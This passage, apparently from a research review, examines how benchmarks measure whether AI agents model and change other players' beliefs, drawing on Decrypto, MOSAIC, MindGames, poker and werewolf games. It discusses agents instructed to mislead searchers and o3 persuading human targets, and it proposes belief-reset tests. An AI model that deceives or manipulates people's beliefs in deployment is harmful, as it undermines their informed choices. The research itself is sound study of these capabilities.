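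The language models' large improvement shows that the program's beliefs matter to the score and that the models failed to discover or keep track of them. But a lack of improvement doesn't show that beliefs are irrelevant to the score. People did no better when they saw the program's beliefs, although the program's choice depends on those beliefs by design. Some people may have been unable to work out which facts to disclose. Riemer and colleagues found something similar in Rock-Paper-Scissors when they told Llama 3 70B the partner's next move. Its regret was still 0.238, nearly three times that of the learning program.

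To isolate the value of knowing beliefs, an experimenter should reveal what each partner knows but no new facts about the environment. Before accepting a task for EnactToM, Juneja and colleagues give every agent all the private information and reject the task if the agents still fail. This removes tasks that are physically too hard, which would otherwise make up 51% of the pool. But the private information includes facts about the house as well as about the partners, so a team that does better with it may have needed only the location of a cabinet.

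### Playing without a model of the opponent

A benchmark also gives weak evidence of belief modelling if an agent that never considers its opponent's beliefs scores as well as the best agents. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) includes agents of this kind. In Decrypto, Alice and Bob share four secret keywords, numbered 1 to 4. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits and gives one public hint for each digit. If keyword 3 is "thunder", her hint for the digit 3 might be "Zeus". Bob and an interceptor, Eve, then guess the code separately before seeing the answer. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct guesses by Eve, and win if they survive eight turns.

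Alice has to make Bob's belief about the code accurate while keeping Eve's close to the base rate of 1 in 24. This gets harder each turn, since Eve sees all the earlier hints and codes. Lupu and colleagues show that to guess as well as possible, Bob must consider what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs.

Their simple agents do none of this and instead use word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Alice picks a hint at random from the words closest to the keyword, Bob matches each hint to the closest keyword, and Eve matches it to the earlier hints. As a team, these agents outperformed all the language models tested. With a large choice of hints, Alice and Bob did very well if they had the same embeddings, but if their embeddings differed, most games ended because Bob misunderstood. For example, "oil" is the 50th closest hint to "fire" in one set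 of embeddings but isn't among the closest 1,000 in the other.

Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games by human teams, then replayed them with a program in place of either Eve or Bob. With an embedding-based Eve, the human team won 20% of the games, the same as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, though the language models intercepted more codes (14 and 15, against 9). With an embedding-based Bob, the team lost every game, compared with winning 17% with Claude and 40% with a human partner. Scoring well as Eve thus requires little beyond inferring a hidden state from visible hints, while playing as Bob with an unfamiliar partner requires more. Ten games are too few to rank the better models.

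Two further experiments test more directly whether language models represent what Eve knows. The first adapts a test in which a child finds pencils in a sweet box and has to say what she expected before opening it. The researchers asked the model playing Eve to guess the keywords, then revealed them in a separate prompt and asked what it had thought they were. To pass the lenient version of the test, the model only had to give an answer that differed from the real keywords, and most models usually did. The strict version required the original guess, and no model passed it more than 10% of the time. Since the model did not see its earlier guess, it could fail the strict version by being inconsistent even if it understood that its belief had been false.

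In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers asked the model playing Alice to give its hints and then predict Eve's guess. All the models except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that Eve would get the code right on nearly every turn, including the first, when she can only guess at random. She succeeded about 52% of the time. Reminding the models that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. A model that really expected Eve to succeed should have given different hints.

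### Resetting the opponent's belief

The most direct test is to change the opponent's belief and measure the effect on the agent's payoff. The experimenter saves the game after the agent has acted and makes two copies, resetting the opponent's belief to the base-rate guess in one and leaving it unchanged in the other. Each copy is then continued many times. If the agent's average payoff is the same in both, the agent gained nothing by changing the opponent's belief.

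*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) presents MOSAIC, a benchmark that shows why the outcome of a game is not enough to measure deception. An informed agent knows which of two boxes contains a reward, and a searcher does not. They take turns for ten rounds, using movement, gaze and facial expressions, and they also speak in three of them. The box nearest to the searcher then opens. The informed agent has to help in some trials and mislead in others, and its instructions tell it either to consider the searcher's beliefs or to act directly on its own preferences. Each of the four combinations has 50 trials, and the score is the share of trials that end as the theory predicts. When the agent is told to mislead by considering the searcher's beliefs, the theory predicts that the box without the reward will open.

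None of the 11 vision-language models, which had at most 14 billion parameters, succeeded across the four conditions. Most gave no clear signal with their movement or gaze. InternVL 14B signaled clearly when it was supposed to help, but the searcher's choices were unrelated to its signals. A reference system with a hand-built component for tracking beliefs succeeded in every condition. Yan and colleagues did not test people, so there is no human score.

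A searcher can go to the wrong box without being deceived. For example, one that always chooses the left-hand box will be wrong whenever the reward is on the right. Yan and colleagues report this bias separately. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the reference system's actions, and its score for misleading rose from about 0.4 to 0.7. But the searcher now tended to choose against the informed agent's signals in every condition, and the scores for helping fell. This looks more like a general change in behaviour than a new ability to mislead when the task calls for it.

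The reference system's success is also ambiguous. When it was supposed to mislead, its movement and gaze still pointed mostly towards the reward. Its gaze score was 0.74, where 1 means consistently towards the reward and a negative score means misdirection. Yet the searcher tended to choose the other box. The searcher may have believed something the informed agent said, or distrusted signals from a rival.

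An experimenter could test whether the earlier signals mattered by resetting the searcher's preference between the boxes. The reset would have to happen while the searcher still had time to walk to the other box, because late in the trial its position matters more than its belief. Resetting the belief after a round of speech in some trials and after a round of movement in others would show which of the two had misled the searcher.

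### A scripted opponent, equilibrium poker and a social deduction game

The table applies the four tests to familiar cases. The row on equilibrium poker uses the betting game, where the opponent calls two-thirds of bets.

| Opponent | Does it act on a belief the agent can change? | Can an agent with no model of it do as well? | Does knowing its beliefs help? | Does resetting its belief change the payoff? |
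|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that considers only the visible board | No | Yes | No | It has no belief to reset |
| Scripted target in MindGames | Yes | No | Yes, for the language models | Yes |
| Equilibrium poker player | No, its response to a bet is fixed | Yes | No | No, if the agent plays the equilibrium too |
| Voters in a social deduction game | Usually | Depends on the role | Depends on the role | Only if their votes change |

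Whether a benchmark with a scripted opponent rewards changing beliefs depends on whether the script stores beliefs and acts on them. A program can react to the agent's moves, for instance by moving a piece that the agent attacks, without any belief about what the agent is hiding. The program in MindGames stores what it has learned and uses it to choose. If the experimenter erased what the persuader had told the program, just before the program chose, it would return to its original choice and the persuader would lose.

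In the betting game, a match against an equilibrium opponent does not reward changing beliefs, even though bluffing is part of equilibrium play in poker. Bluffs break even against this opponent, so an agent that bets its strong hands wins 1.33 per deal whether it bluffs with all, a third or none of its weak hands. The honest agent earned only 1.00 earlier because its opponent knew it was honest and folded.

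Resetting the opponent's belief leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the agent plays the equilibrium, and after each bet the experimenter resets the opponent's probability for a strong hand from 0.75 to 0.5, then lets her choose the best response. She will always call. The agent wins 3 with strong hands and loses 1 with bluffs, so it averages 1/2 × 3 − 1/6 × 1 = 1.33, the same as without the reset. But an agent that bets every hand against the fully trusting opponent wins 2 per deal, and the same reset cuts this to 1. The rules are the same in both cases, but the agent gains from manipulating the opponent's belief only in the second. In larger poker games, an agent that plays badly still does worse against an equilibrium opponent, so its winnings measure how well it avoids mistakes.

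Riemer and colleagues treat the preference for equilibrium play as the main objection to their position. An equilibrium strategy protects an agent against the worst possible opponent, but it doesn't exploit a weak one. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, for example, choosing each move equally often is an equilibrium strategy, but it gains nothing on average against a partner who always plays Rock. They accept that equilibrium play is best when all the agents are AI systems in a closed setting, but not when an agent meets people or other imperfect players. They also acknowledge that people will not want an adversarial agent to exploit them, and they see this as another reason to measure how well it can do so.

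Voters in social deduction games usually act on their beliefs, as they did in MafiaScope. But players in different roles have different tasks. An ordinary villager mainly has to infer who the werewolves are, whereas a werewolf has to keep the villagers from finding out. A Seer who has identified a werewolf also needs to change beliefs, by convincing the others of the truth. A single rating, such as those in arenas that score only outcomes, combines performance on all these tasks.

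An experimenter could run the remaining tests for the werewolf role with existing tools. The agent without a model of its opponents could be a werewolf that makes the same prepared statements in every game and picks its victims at random. If it wins as often as a language model, the language model's wins are poor evidence that the model understands the villagers. MafiaScope already records each player's private suspicions, so the experimenter could show these to a werewolf and see whether it wins more often.

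Resetting a belief is harder with language models, because they do not store it in one place. The experimenter can go back to the moment before a vote, delete the werewolf's statements from the villagers' conversations and ask the villagers to vote again. But any deletion removes information and may disrupt the conversation, so she should compare the result with what happens when she deletes the same number of statements by an innocent player.

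### Habits that shift beliefs

A benchmark can pass all four tests without showing how an agent changes its opponent's beliefs. Suppose training has rewarded Ben for staying with the group, and he does so whenever he is the saboteur. Ann's estimate of the probability that he is the saboteur falls, but Ben may have learned only that this behaviour leads to wins. Even the red agents in Rescue the General could be acting from habit. Their bonus used a second-order calculation of blue's beliefs, but only during training, and the trained policy need not repeat it.

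Gurney gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. In simulations, automata that follow a few fixed rules evolve to cooperate and fight with each other, and few people would credit them with theory of mind. In a well-known experiment, people respond faster when a figure on the screen shares their view of some dots. Researchers took this as a sign that people automatically adopt the figure's perspective, but an arrow in place of the figure has the same effect.

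In the follow-up to MindGames, Moore and colleagues replaced the programmed target with people who were assigned likes and dislikes. In the hidden version, the language model o3 persuaded these people in 51% of games, compared with 6% against the program. Human persuaders succeeded in 34%. The researchers conclude that o3 can persuade people through means such as rhetoric, without planning around what those people believe.

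The result is suggestive, but people may also have made their beliefs easier to infer, because unlike the program they could volunteer what they knew and wanted. The researchers also excluded 182 of 413 games because the target's first choice did not fit its assigned values, which left 43 or 44 hidden games for each kind of persuader. With so few games, o3's lead over the human persuaders could be due to chance.

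The persuaders' questions and disclosures are better evidence of how they worked. In hidden games against the program, people asked about its knowledge or values 6.1 times on average and disclosed 2.5 facts. When they could see its knowledge and values, they asked only 3.4 times and disclosed about the same number of facts. o3 asked 4.7 times and disclosed 5.3 facts in hidden games, compared with 3.3 times and 4.0 facts in revealed ones. It disclosed more facts when it knew less about its target, although winning requires disclosing exactly the right ones. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between cues and behaviour, while people also have a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices. They add that poor planning, limited memory or an uncooperative target could also explain the difference.

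The accuracy gap is the same whether Ben misled Ann out of habit or on purpose, but knowing which it was helps predict what he will do in a new situation.

An experimenter can test whether Ben is following a habit or using a model of Ann's beliefs by changing what Ann believes while keeping Ben's surroundings the same. For example, the experimenter might tell Ben that Ann has already seen him sabotage the generator on a camera, or that Ann believes saboteurs stay close to the group. If he is following a habit, he will stay with the group as usual. If he is using a model of Ann's beliefs, he should stop relying on staying close in the first case, and he may walk off alone in the second. Neither situation should have occurred in training, because Ben could have learned a separate habit for it. He should also be able to say where the camera is and what it recorded, since otherwise he may have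 failed to adapt only because he missed the message.

Such trials cannot settle the matter completely. Riemer and colleagues note that policies with and without an explicit model can produce the same behaviour, so a large enough collection of habits could pass any finite test. But habits become a less plausible explanation as Ben adapts correctly to more changes that his training did not cover. If the experimenter can also find where Ben's network represents Ann's belief, she can alter that representation directly. If his actions changed to match, that would be stronger evidence than his behaviour alone that he uses the representation to decide what to do.
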